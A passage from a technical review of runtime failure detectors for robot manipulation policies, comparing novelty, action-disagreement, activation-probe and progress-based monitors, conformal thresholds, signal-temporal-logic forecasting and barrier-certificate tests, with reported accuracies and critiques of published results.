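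A monitor that tracks phases is less sensitive to the robot's speed, because a grasp is the same phase whether it is fast or slow. The test set for RoboMonitor included rollouts in which the controller ran at different rates, although Ajith and colleagues report only the combined results. A monitor that recognizes phases can also have a separate time limit for each. Suppose that, in successful rollouts, the jar robot sometimes takes 25 seconds to align the lid but never more than five to reach for the jar. A single limit for all phases would have to be at least 25 seconds to avoid false alarms, so a robot that froze on its way to the jar would lose almost half of its minute before the alarm. With separate limits, the alarm would come after five seconds.

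## Can the policy's own internal signals reveal that it is failing?

A progress model such as Robometer processes camera images that the policy has already processed to choose its movements. Some monitors avoid this duplication by reusing numbers that the policy computes anyway. The fastest takes 0.026 milliseconds per check, compared with 550 milliseconds for Robometer in the same test.

These monitors use signals from different stages of the policy. An encoder turns the camera images and joint readings into an embedding, which a monitor can compare with embeddings from successful rollouts. Later layers process the embedding, and their intermediate results, called activations, may contain information about how the task is going. The final layer produces a sequence of predicted movements, called an action chunk, which a monitor can check for consistency.

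Computing signals from the action chunk can slow the policy, because measuring uncertainty usually requires predicting several alternative chunks for the same moment. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) found that predicting ten chunks instead of one made the model π0 about 1.5 times slower and its variant π0-FAST 2.2 times slower.

### Is the input familiar?

One approach is to learn only what the policy's input looks like when all goes well. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, do this with a system called FAIL-Detect. They train a network to transform the observations in successful demonstrations, step by step, into random noise with a standard bell-curve distribution. Values far from zero are rare in such noise. If the network turns a new observation $o$ into $z(o)$, the suspicion score is

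$$s(o) = \lVert z(o) \rVert^2,$$

which tends to be large when the demonstrations contain nothing like $o$. Conformal calibration on successful rollouts then gives a threshold that varies over the course of the task.

Xu and colleagues compared this score with eight others on four simulated tasks and on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel and wiped up a spill. They varied the conditions, for example by moving the camera up 10 cm partway through a rollout, crumpling the towel beforehand or replacing it with a green one. The density score had the best accuracy more often than any other. The best score in each condition averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on the real robot, so a monitor with one fixed score would do somewhat worse. Many alarms coincided with visible mistakes, such as a part slipping out of the gripper or a failed second fold.

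On the real robot under changed conditions, most of the scores flagged most rollouts when their thresholds came from ordinary rollouts, in some cases including nearly all the successful ones. Xu and colleagues point out that many of these successes were slow or jittery and perhaps deserved an alarm. Setting a new threshold from successes under the changed conditions helped, but the owner of a household robot can't collect calibration rollouts for an unexpected change. The learned scores also sometimes depended more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images, and a score like that may detect a missed grasp but not a crooked lid.

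Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, instead measure novelty with two networks that both receive the policy's embedding of the current observation. One has fixed random weights, so its output is arbitrary but always the same for a given input. The other is trained on successful rollouts to reproduce that output. The two outputs are close on familiar inputs but usually differ on unfamiliar ones, so the distance between them serves as the novelty score.

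### Do the predicted movements agree?

Alternative chunks for the same moment can differ widely just because there are two good ways to reach a jar. Suppose the policy proposes eight gripper positions. In one case, four lie 10 cm to the left of the jar and four lie 10 cm to the right, a clear choice between two routes. In another, the eight are spread evenly, 2 cm apart, from 7 cm on the left to 7 cm on the right. The variance is 100 cm² in the first case and only 21 cm² in the second, so a monitor based on variance would raise the alarm in the wrong case.

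Römer and colleagues use entropy, which measures how many different options the predictions are spread over. They sort the predicted positions into bins and calculate

$$E = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of predictions in bin $k$. With bins 2 cm wide, the two clear routes give an entropy of 1 and the smear gives 3. The full score adds up the entropies for all the movements in the chunk. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes another way to generate alternatives, which is to make small changes to the policy's weights and measure how much the predicted movements differ.

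Like Sentinel's fast detector, *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) compares the overlapping parts of successive chunks, but it avoids the extra predictions by using only the single chunk that the policy predicts anyway. It divides the mismatch by the distance that the new chunk covers, so a mismatch of 1 cm counts ten times as much when the gripper is moving 2 cm to fit a lid as when it is moving 20 cm across the counter. Since a policy can reasonably change its plan once, the score is a running average in which each new value has a weight of only 10%. The score becomes high only if the policy keeps changing its plan.

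### Combining novelty and disagreement

Römer and colleagues combine their novelty and entropy scores in a monitor called FIPER. It sums each score over the most recent steps and raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds. The monitor requires both because a policy can often handle an unfamiliar scene, and its predictions can be briefly uncertain in a rollout that ends well, but unfamiliarity and uncertainty together suggest failure.

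They tested FIPER on three simulated and two real tasks, in ordinary conditions and with unusual objects or starting positions. Balanced accuracy averaged 78%, compared with 67% for novelty alone, 74% for entropy alone and 69% for FAIL-Detect's density score. It ranged from 66% for sorting blocks to 96% for pushing a chair. The average also conceals a large choice about false alarms:

| Alarm if | Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
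|---|---|---|---|
| both scores are high | conformal, for the whole rollout | 72% | 16% |
| both scores are high | set separately for each step | 91% | 35% |
| either score is high | conformal, for the whole rollout | 98% | 82% |
| either score is high | set separately for each step | 100% | 95% |

The first two rows have the same balanced accuracy, but a household would probably find the monitor in the second row unbearable. A monitor that requires only one high score is nearly useless because it stops most successful rollouts.

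The stricter rule can also miss failures. In Sentinel's cloth task, the policy dropped the cloth too early, yet its successive predictions still agreed. If its alternative chunks also agreed, the entropy would stay low and FIPER would raise no alarm, no matter how unfamiliar the scene was.

Seligmann and colleagues chose the opposite rule and raise an alarm if either of their two scores is high. Besides the mismatch between chunks, they measure how far the activations $f$ just before the policy's final layer lie from those in its training data:

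$$d = (f - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f - \mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over the training data and $\Sigma$ describes how much the activations normally vary. If two activations vary independently, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to $d$ for one that normally varies by about 1, but only 0.25 for one that normally varies by about 10. The monitor calculates $d$ for each movement in the chunk and keeps the largest value. Many VLAs generate their movements from random noise. Different noise would change the activations even if the camera image stayed the same, so the monitor uses the same noise every time.

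The tests covered six real tasks with two VLAs, π0.5 and X-VLA, with about 80 rollouts per policy on each task. Disagreement between chunks worked well when the robot made fast, jerky movements. The activation distance tended to catch more failures when the robot kept repeating the same attempt or made a routine movement that didn't fit the scene. It also usually gave earlier warnings.

Combining the chunk mismatch with the activation distance was reliable across tasks, but it often did worse than the better of the two alone. In a kitchen task with π0.5, average precision was 0.99 for the mismatch, 0.62 for the distance and 0.74 for the two together. Across all 12 task-policy pairs, the published values average 0.89 for the mismatch alone and 0.86 for the combination. The activation distance therefore helps mainly by giving earlier warning. The whole monitor added 1–3 milliseconds to predictions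 that took 77 or 136 milliseconds, so a robot could run it at every step. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss failures in which the robot confidently stops or ignores its instruction.

### Learning from failed rollouts

Gu and colleagues object to treating novelty as failure, because people will regularly give a general-purpose robot tasks it has never done. Their monitor, SAFE, learns from both successful and failed rollouts. In a simulated benchmark, they projected the activations of π0-FAST onto a plane and found that failing rollouts from different tasks ended up in the same region, which they call a "failure zone". One rollout entered this region just after the robot dropped a pot. If failures in different tasks produce similar activations, a monitor trained on some tasks could detect failures in others.

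SAFE is a small network that turns the policy's activations into a failure score. In one version, the network outputs a number between 0 and 1 at each step, and the monitor sums these numbers. Training pushes the numbers toward 1 in failed rollouts and toward 0 in successful ones. People only have to label each rollout as a success or a failure. The monitor adds less than a millisecond per prediction.

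In simulation, this version had an average AUROC of 0.81 on tasks from its training and 0.78 on new ones. On a real arm, with 13 tasks and 60 rollouts of each, it reached 0.87 on the training tasks but only 0.64 on new ones, which was still better than every other method tested. The projected activations from the real robot showed no clear failure zone. Gu and colleagues suspect that the real tasks were too varied for their failures to have much in common.

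Another weakness is that SAFE learns from labels that cover whole rollouts. If a robot grasps a carrot correctly and then drops it next to the bowl, training treats the good grasp as part of the failure. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* still uses human labels for whole rollouts, but its training method identifies the failing moments within them.

The method, Hide-and-Seek, starts from the assumption that at least one moment in a failed rollout should look worse than every moment in a successful one. Suppose the monitor currently gives a failed rollout the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.8, and a successful one 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1. The training compares only the peaks:

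$$\max\big(0,\; m - \text{peak}_{\text{failed}} + \text{peak}_{\text{successful}}\big).$$

With a margin $m$ of 1, the penalty is 1 − 0.8 + 0.4 = 0.6. Training reduces it by raising the 0.8 and lowering the 0.4. The penalty does not apply directly to the early steps of the failed rollout, which may have been good.

A further penalty trains the monitor to give higher scores after a failure starts than before it. Training treats the sharpest rise in the scores as the start of the failure, and the penalty applies unless the average score after that rise exceeds the average before it by a set margin. In the example, the sharpest rise is the jump from 0.1 to 0.7. The average is 0.13 before it and 0.75 after it, so the scores already satisfy a margin of 0.5. This penalty doesn't work alone, because an untrained monitor's sharpest rise is meaningless. On simulated tasks with π0, balanced accuracy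 was 60% with only this penalty, 86% with only the comparison of peaks, and 89% with both.

Hide-and-Seek did better than SAFE on new tasks in every test. With OpenVLA in simulation, its balanced accuracy was 83%, compared with 78% for the better version of SAFE. On a real arm with π0.5, it reached 91% on new cube tasks and 97% on new kitchen tasks, compared with 80% and 88% for SAFE. All these figures are averages over thresholds that allow fairly frequent false alarms, in 15–25% of successful rollouts.

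The paper also compares Hide-and-Seek with a VLM that watched the same rollouts. Hide-and-Seek had a balanced accuracy of 84% and took about a millisecond per step, while the VLM had 71% and took 2.3 seconds. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the VLM because a single wrong verdict on any frame was enough to count the whole rollout as a failure. The VLM was also fairly small, with eight billion parameters.

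### Reading the remaining work from the activations

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, estimate progress from the policy's activations and so need no failed rollouts. They take their labels from the clock, as Liang and colleagues do for successful recordings, but use the share of time remaining, $\zeta_t = 1 - t/T$. They then fit a linear probe, the simplest possible readout:

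$$\hat\zeta_t = w^\top z_t + b.$$

Here $z_t$ contains the activations of one layer at time $t$, averaged over the parts of the input. Fitting sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, about 2,000 numbers in total. The policy has already computed $z_t$, so the monitor only has to multiply and add.

To get a suspicion score, the monitor compares the estimate with the schedule of a typical success. If successful demonstrations last $\mu$ seconds on average, the score is

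$$s_t = \hat\zeta_t - \Big(1 - \frac{t}{\mu}\Big).$$

A positive score means that the robot is behind schedule. Suppose closing and shelving the jar normally takes 40 seconds. After 20 seconds, half of the work should remain. If the lid is on crooked and the probe still estimates that 0.8 of it remains, the score is 0.3. If the estimate stays at 0.8 and the alarm threshold is 0.4, the alarm sounds 24 seconds into the task. A robot that is ahead of schedule has a negative score and triggers no alarm.

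This formula can also cause a false alarm when a rollout is slow but correct. If the robot does everything correctly but needs 60 seconds, the probe's estimate reaches 0 at the end, when the schedule is at −0.5. The score is then 0.5, and the monitor has raised an alarm.

In simulation, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained the probe on 300 successful demonstrations of six tasks, then tested it and the other monitors on the same 600 rollouts of π0.5, half of them failures. The AUROC values below use a monitor's highest score during a rollout as its score for the whole rollout. For the last column, they trained each monitor on three tasks and tested it on the other three, repeating this for all 20 possible splits.

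| Monitor | Source of the signal | Needs failures | Time per verdict | AUROC | AUROC on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect on image features | input | no | 7.3 ms | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| FIPER, novelty only | input | no | 0.25 ms | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| FAIL-Detect on activations | activations | no | 0.17 ms | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| SAFE, summed version | activations | yes | 0.12 ms | 0.93 | 0.90 |
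| Progress Probes | activations | no | 0.026 ms | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| FIPER, entropy only | actions | no | 1.1 ms | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Sentinel's fast detector | actions | no | 0.40 ms | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Robometer | separate model | yes | 550 ms | 0.78 | not tested |
| Robometer, trained further on these tasks | separate model | yes | 550 ms | 0.92 | not tested |

The probe nearly matches the best monitors that learn from failures, even though it is a single linear formula. It is worse at ranking individual moments, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.89 for SAFE. The times for the action-based methods apparently exclude the extra predictions they need. Xu and colleagues measured 1.45 seconds per step for Sentinel's fast detector with 256 sampled chunks. The same detector caught 99% of failures when two robots had to close a box, but here it did no better than guessing, so a good result with one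 policy and task is weak evidence that a detector will work with another.

AUROC doesn't show when the alarms come. With thresholds that allow false alarms in 5% of successful rollouts, Bhardwaj and colleagues found these detection rates:

| Share of the rollout elapsed | Progress Probes | SAFE, version with memory | Robometer, trained further |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| 50% | 19% | 37% | 34% |
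| 75% | 54% | 59% | 62% |
| 100% | 64% | 72% | 72% |

Catching 64% of failures by the end is not much help, because by then a simple time limit would catch every rollout that has not finished. The share caught by the halfway point is more useful, and it is low, at 19%. SAFE's version with memory had caught more failures by then, but its summed version had caught only 8% after learning from the same failures, so learning from failures doesn't by itself make alarms earlier.

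### How much of the score is just a clock?

The AUROC values are harder to interpret because the lag formula includes elapsed time. Even if the probe's estimate never changed, the score would rise with $t/\mu$. Many simulators end a rollout as soon as the robot succeeds but let a failed one run to the time limit, so failed rollouts would have the highest peak scores even if the probe had learned nothing. Gu and colleagues noticed this problem in their simulated tests, where a monitor that only counted seconds would have looked perfect. They cut all rollouts of a task to the length of the shortest one before comparing them. Römer and colleagues found a similar effect in monitors that add up their scores over the whole rollout. These monitors seemed to detect failures mainly by the length of the rollout.

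Bhardwaj and colleagues don't describe such a correction or include a baseline that uses only elapsed time. Scoring individual moments doesn't remove the problem, because they label every moment after a mistake as failing, and those moments tend to come late.

Elapsed time can't explain everything, though, because the choice of activations also matters. Bhardwaj and colleagues fitted probes to the activations of other models and used the same formula. The AUROC was 0.93 with π0.5, 0.88 with PaliGemma (the general VLM that π0.5 is built on) and 0.61 with Robometer before further training. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that learning to predict movements gives a network better information about progress. That may be right, but PaliGemma came close without any training on robot movements, so most of the useful information seems to be available to an ordinary VLM.

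### Results on a real arm

Bhardwaj and colleagues repeated the comparison on a real Franka arm with six tasks. Each had ten successful and ten failed rollouts, and a person marked the moment when each failure began. The table shows how well the monitors ranked single moments, as AUROC:

| Task | Progress Probes | FAIL-Detect on activations | SAFE, summed version | Robometer, trained further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
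| Stack a block on another | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Put a knife in a bowl | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Pick up a spoon without pushing another off the plate | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Move an open candy bag without spilling | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Move an open coffee bag without spilling | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Pour coffee beans without spilling | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
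| Mean of the six values | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Average printed in the paper | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The printed averages do not match the means of their rows. Progress Probes has the highest printed average, but FAIL-Detect has the highest actual mean. The printed figures might come from pooling moments from all six tasks before calculating the AUROC, which can give a different result, but the paper describes them as averages across the tasks.

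The ranking depends almost entirely on the coffee-bean pouring task. Without it, the mean is 0.81 for Progress Probes and 0.76 for FAIL-Detect. The probes' AUROC of 0.26 on that task is much worse than guessing. Bhardwaj and colleagues offer a plausible reason for poor performance: beans can spill by chance even when the robot moves normally, and a few spilled beans occupy only a small part of the image, so the activations may hardly change. But in a second experiment, probes trained without data from the pouring task reached 0.84 on it. It is hard to see why leaving out the relevant data would help so much, and one of the two values may be a mistake.

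The second experiment tested every monitor on tasks absent from its training. Progress Probes averaged 0.81, and this time the average matches the individual values. FAIL-Detect came second with 0.69. The result is encouraging, but the lag formula needs a task's typical duration, and the paper doesn't explain where that number came from for new tasks.

### Failure or only unfamiliarity?

If these signals measured only unfamiliarity, they would stop working on new tasks, where successes and failures are equally unfamiliar. Monitors that learn what is normal from successes do lose much of their accuracy on new tasks. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' simulation, the AUROC of FAIL-Detect on activations fell from 0.90 to 0.63. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* reports a similar drop for a method based on the distance between activations, from a balanced accuracy of 67% to 51%, where guessing would score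 50%.

SAFE, Progress Probes and FIPER's entropy score kept most of their accuracy on new tasks in the same simulation, so they seem to measure something closer to failure itself. FAIL-Detect and Progress Probes used the same policy's activations, so the difference between their results comes from what each monitor was trained to compute from them. FAIL-Detect detects differences from past activations, while Progress Probes estimates the remaining work, and that estimate can still be roughly right on a new task.

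Römer and colleagues tested this more directly by dividing rollouts into four groups, according to whether the robot succeeded and whether the conditions were unusual. A pure novelty detector would give successes in unusual conditions higher scores than failures in ordinary ones. On average, FIPER's novelty and entropy scores were both higher for the failures in ordinary conditions. This is good evidence that even its novelty score measures more than unfamiliarity, at least for policies that do only one task. But scores for failures and successes can overlap heavily even when their averages differ. An older clustering method also gave failures higher average scores than successes, yet it raised false alarms in 76% of successful rollouts.

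An early alarm may come before the robot has made any mistake. With π0-FAST in simulation, SAFE predicted 40% of the failures after the first step, when the robot had hardly moved. At that point, the score could reflect only the scene and the instruction, and perhaps how difficult they are for this policy. Such a forecast can help a person step in before anything breaks, but it would be a poor basis for stopping a robot that often succeeds at difficult tasks.

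Simulated results are an unreliable guide to performance on real robots. SAFE's AUROC on new tasks was 0.90 in Bhardwaj and colleagues' simulation, but only 0.60 on their real arm and 0.64 in the tests by Gu and colleagues. For a robot that will face new tasks, Progress Probes look like the most promising of these monitors, because they still performed well on the real arm and need no examples of failure. This evidence comes from a single study of one policy, with 120 real rollouts.

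None of the monitors checks an explicit safety rule. If the robot's elbow knocks a glass off the counter while the gripper closes the jar on schedule, the remaining work falls as usual and successive chunks may agree perfectly. The scene might become unusual enough to raise a novelty score, but the score would not show whether the robot had broken a rule, or which one. The score might also stay low if the demonstrators often knocked things over.

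Activations could still be useful for checking rules. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite earlier work in which linear probes recovered the gripper's position and the state of objects from a VLA's activations. A similar probe might estimate whether a predicate such as "the jar is closed" is true and pass the result to an automaton, with almost no extra computation. The probe would need training on labeled examples of open and closed jars, and it could fail in the same unfamiliar scenes as the policy because both would depend on the same activations.

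## When should the alarm sound, and what can be guaranteed about it?

A suspicion score becomes an alarm only when someone chooses a threshold, and the resulting error rate can differ widely from the one the designer had in mind. Suppose a monitor has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step of a good rollout. At 20 steps per second, 15 seconds of work gives 300 steps. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

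$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%.$$

To get this down to 5%, the designer would have to cut the chance per step to about one in 5,800. The true figure is usually lower than 95% because the errors aren't independent, but calculating it requires knowing how the errors are related.

Calibrating on the highest score of each successful rollout, as described earlier, makes this calculation unnecessary because each rollout contributes one number, however many steps it has. The procedure is even simpler for a score that never falls, such as the summed disagreement in Sentinel's fast detector. Agia points out that if such a sum passes the threshold at any time, it is still above the threshold at the end, so calibration can use the final value alone.

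### How many of the alarms are real?

When failures are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false alarm rate is correct. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' simulation, where half of the rollouts were failures, Progress Probes detected 64% of failures and raised false alarms in 5% of successful rollouts. If a robot at home failed in only 5% of its rollouts, then in 1,000 rollouts the same monitor would catch 32 of the 50 failures and interrupt about 48 of the 950 successes, so about six in ten alarms would be false.

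In general, if a share $p$ of rollouts fail, the detection rate is $d$ and the false alarm rate is $f$, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}.$$

Even a monitor that caught every failure would raise this share only from 40% to 51%. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.4% would raise it to 89% if the detection rate stayed the same, but the higher threshold this requires would also miss more failures. Conformal calibration at 0.4% also needs at least 249 successful rollouts.

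Whether four real alarms in ten are enough depends on how much harm false alarms and missed failures do. Suppose an unnecessary interruption takes one minute of the owner's time and a broken glass takes 20. If a real alarm prevents the breakage, alarms are worthwhile when more than one in 21 is real. If the only harm is that the jar stays on the counter, which takes the owner a minute to fix, more than half of the alarms should be real. This is a reason to use different thresholds for different kinds of failure. The designer can't set the threshold to 1/21, though, because a suspicion score is usually not a probability. Instead, the designer has to measure the share of real alarms in rollouts where failures are about as common as they will be in use.

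### What a conformal guarantee covers

The calibration in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) is typical. For each task, it uses 19 successful rollouts and allows false alarms in 5% of successes, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 rollouts' peak scores.

The 5% is an average over both new rollouts and all the sets of 19 that the experimenters could have collected, but a robot uses the threshold from one particular set. If those 19 rollouts happened to be unusually smooth, the threshold is too low for every rollout that follows. The actual false alarm rate exceeds 10% whenever all 19 peaks fall in the lower 90% of the distribution, which has a probability of $0.9^{19}$, or about 14%. With 199 calibration rollouts, the probability of exceeding 10% would be under 1%. A small test can't rule out a high rate either. The surgical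 study used 20 further successes per task, and even a monitor with no false alarms in 20 successes could have an actual rate of almost 14%.

To make the threshold depend less on the choice of rollouts, *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) calculates a threshold from a random half of the successful rollouts, repeats this 32 times and takes the average. It also smooths each score over a window of 50 values before finding the peak, so that a brief spike doesn't determine the threshold.

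An average over rollouts can hide large differences between them. If nine in ten rollouts take place in daylight and never trigger a false alarm, while the rest take place in the evening and trigger one half the time, the overall false alarm rate is 5%. That may meet the guarantee, but the monitor is too unreliable to use in the evening. A separate evening threshold would fix this, provided someone has identified the problem and has enough evening rollouts to set it.

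The guarantee doesn't limit missed failures. A monitor that ignored the robot and raised an alarm in a random 5% of rollouts would satisfy it, but would catch only 5% of failures. The same rank argument can limit misses if the calibration rollouts are failures, but this requires recording failures that resemble future ones, and the guarantee then no longer limits false alarms.

Even a well-calibrated threshold can become wrong during a long deployment. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* lists changes in the environment and operator behavior, worn hardware, and drifting sensors among the possible causes.

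### Good ranking, frequent warnings

A monitor with a high AUROC can still give frequent warnings. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) ran OpenVLA on five simulated tasks, with 100 episodes in each visual condition. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle reduced the policy's success rate from 57% to 17%. Mahato and Ren then fitted a linear probe to one layer's activations to distinguish the steps shortly before a failure from earlier ones.

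In the failed episodes with the black rectangle, the probe distinguished the last 15 steps before the failure from other steps with an AUROC of 0.972. Its average precision was only 0.352 because those steps are rare, so false alarms on even a small share of the ordinary steps can outnumber them. A baseline that measured how much the predicted movements changed when the image changed slightly had an AUROC of 0.496, no better than guessing.

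Mahato and Ren set the warning threshold at the 95th percentile of single-step scores from episodes with unaltered images. In those episodes, a warning was active for only 2.63% of the steps, but these steps were spread over an average of 3.32 separate warnings per episode. A robot that paused for each warning would stop about three times in a typical task. Some of the warnings may have been correct, since the policy often failed even with unaltered images, but a household would hardly tolerate so many.

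The same probe's AUROC was also much lower, at 0.689 on the failed episodes, when Mahato and Ren shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it. Changing the colors caused no failures, which is odd because the policy failed 43 times out of 100 with unchanged images. Without any failures, they could not measure how well the probe detects them under changed colors.

Even the 0.972 is probably optimistic. The fitting and test episodes shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, and simple automatic rules marked when each failure began, with no human check. Mahato and Ren therefore interpret the result as a separation found in hindsight, not as evidence that the probe can predict new failures. They also checked the warning threshold on the same episodes they used to set it, so it could produce more warnings in new episodes.

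### Forecasting whether a rule will be broken

A monitor that can forecast the robot's movements can raise an alarm before the robot violates an explicit safety rule. The forecast's robustness score measures the margin by which the robot is predicted to satisfy the rule, and conformal calibration estimates how large the errors in such forecasts tend to be. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022) developed this method for rules in signal temporal logic in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*.

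Suppose a robot has to stay at least 10 cm away from a person's hand for the next two seconds. A network forecasts the movements of both, and in the forecast they come no closer than 15 cm, so the predicted margin $\hat\rho$ is 5 cm. For each calibration rollout, the monitor's designer has calculated how much the forecast overestimated the true margin $\rho$:

$$R = \hat\rho - \rho.$$

The usual rank formula picks one of these errors as the allowance $C$. Suppose $C$ is 3 cm for an allowed error of 10%. If the predicted margin is 5 cm, the true margin is at least 2 cm with 90% probability, and the monitor certifies the rule. If the predicted margin is 2 cm, the lower bound is −1 cm and the monitor can't certify the rule. An alarm at that point means the monitor can't rule out a violation, though a violation may still be unlikely.

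Lindemann and colleagues call this the direct method. Their indirect method puts a safety region around the forecast position at every future step and calculates the score for the worst positions within those regions. The result shows which part of a rule is in danger, which could help a program choose a new plan. But all the regions have to be correct at once, so the method divides the allowed error among them. With 200 future steps and a total allowed error of 5%, each step gets 0.025%, which requires at least 3,999 calibration rollouts, compared with 19 for the direct method.

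Lindemann and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated F-16 that had to stay above 750 meters for the next two seconds. They had 5,680 calibration flights, which was enough for both methods. In 100 test flights, neither method certified a flight that went on to break the rule. The direct method's allowance covered the forecast error in 96 of the 100 flights, close to the guaranteed 95%. For a simulated car that had to stay near the center of its lane, they had only 200 calibration drives per controller and used the direct method alone. It wrongly certified one of 100 test drives with one controller and none with the other.

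The forecasting network doesn't need retraining when the rule changes, but each guarantee covers only one check at a time fixed in advance, such as step 230 of the flight. A monitor that makes a new forecast at every step could be wrong at any of them. Hoxha and colleagues computed similar bounds from images, though for the recent past, and could certify far fewer moments when the guarantee had to cover all of them. Lindemann and colleagues' networks forecast measured quantities, such as altitude, not camera images. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023), a follow-up, addresses changed conditions.

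A monitor can also look ahead by checking what the robot could still do. Suppose the rule is "the jar is on the shelf within one minute", the jar is 50 cm from the shelf, four seconds remain and the arm can move at most 10 cm per second. The rule isn't broken yet, but the arm can cover only 40 cm in the time left, so no movement can satisfy it. *Model predictive online monitoring of dynamical systems for nested signal temporal logic* (Han, Li and Yin, 2026) describes a monitor that raises the alarm as soon as a rule can no longer be satisfied.

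The calculation runs backward from the deadline. At the deadline, the jar has to be on the shelf. One second earlier, it has to be within 10 cm, and two seconds earlier within 20 cm. A program computes these feasible regions in advance, so during the task the monitor only has to look up whether the current state is inside the region for that time. Han and colleagues extend earlier work to rules with one temporal operator inside another. In their heating example, a room's temperature may leave the 20–25 °C range but has to return within five minutes. Two temperature curves are identical until minute 13, when the monitor raises an alarm for one of them because no heater setting can bring the room back into range in time.

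Han and colleagues prove that their monitor has no false or missed alarms. The proof requires an exact model of how the system responds to every command, and for complicated systems their program only approximates the regions on a grid. In the worst case, each additional time step doubles the advance computation once for every predicate in the rule, so two predicates over 20 steps can require about a trillion cases. Their examples have one or two state variables, but a kitchen robot needs more to describe its joints and the many objects on a counter.

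"No missed alarms" also has a narrow meaning. The monitor checks whether any sequence of commands could still satisfy the rule, not whether the learned policy will produce one. If the robot freezes with the jar 10 cm from the shelf and 30 seconds left, success remains possible for another 29 seconds, and the monitor raises no alarm during that time. The alarm comes at the latest sensible moment, so detecting the freeze earlier still requires a progress estimate.

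### Testing at every step

Statisticians have a way to check evidence repeatedly without increasing the chance of a false alarm with each check. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to robots.

A barrier certificate is a function $B$ that assigns a danger value to every state of the system. The value is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and on average doesn't rise from one step to the next. Under these conditions, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the value at the start. For example, a robot that starts in a state with a value of 0.05 has at most a 5% chance of becoming unsafe. When a neural network has learned $B$ from data, the condition that the value doesn't rise on average may be false, or may become false when a motor wears out. Cao and colleagues' monitor tests this condition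 while the robot works.

The test resembles a series of bets that the danger value will rise. The monitor starts with a stake of $M_0 = 1$ and updates it at each step:

$$M_{t+1} = M_t\,\big(1 + \lambda_t\,(B_{t+1} - B_t)\big).$$

The size of the bet, $\lambda_t$, depends only on what has already happened. Suppose a rise multiplies the stake by 1.1 and an equally large fall multiplies it by 0.9. Alternating rises and falls slowly reduce the stake, but 25 rises in a row multiply it by almost 11.

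If the certificate is valid, the danger value doesn't rise on average, so the bets have no advantage and the expected stake never exceeds 1. The chance that the stake ever reaches 10 is then at most 10%. If it were higher, a player could stop on reaching 10 and end up with more than the starting stake on average, which is impossible when the bets have no advantage. In general, the monitor raises an alarm when the stake reaches $1/\alpha$. The chance of a false alarm is then at most $\alpha$ however long the rollout lasts, and no calibration rollouts are needed.

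In this test, an alarm is false if it sounds while the certificate is valid. An alarm during a successful rollout can be correct, because a robot may break the condition on $B$ and still finish its task safely. The robot may also reach an unsafe state without triggering an alarm, since even a valid certificate allows a small chance of that.

The choice of bets affects how much the monitor detects. Always betting as much as possible without risking a negative stake is equivalent to tracking the ratio of the current danger value to its starting value. Cao and colleagues instead adjust the bet to recent changes and don't bet while the value has been falling. They tested both strategies on a simulated system whose certificate was wrong from the beginning, with a permitted false alarm rate of 5%. The alarm rate exceeded 5% from 78% of the starting states with the adjusted bets, compared with 24%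 with the maximum bets.

Cao and colleagues tested whether alarms could prevent harm by running the policy π0.5 in a simulator. The robot had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or put a wine bottle on a rack. A rollout counted as unsafe if the arm left a defined workspace. They introduced six faults, such as rotating the movement commands by 90–180° or pushing the hand with a constant force. After an alarm, the robot stopped and locked its joints. The table shows the results for the 180 rollouts with a fault, using three versions of the threshold. The impatient version starts low and rises, and the patient one starts high and falls.

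| Threshold | Limit on the false alarm rate | Rollouts with an alarm | Unsafe rollouts | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stop | – | – | 46.11% | 6.67% |
| Impatient | about 27% | 76.11% | 10.56% | 5.56% |
| Constant | 10% | 72.78% | 22.22% | 5.56% |
| Patient | 10% | 35.00% | 36.11% | 6.67% |

Cao and colleagues' main result uses the impatient threshold, which reduced the unsafe rollouts from 83 to 19 but has a weaker guarantee. Their formula for this threshold gives a limit of about 27%, even though they set $\alpha$ to 10%. The 10% limit does hold for the constant threshold, with which 40 rollouts were still unsafe.

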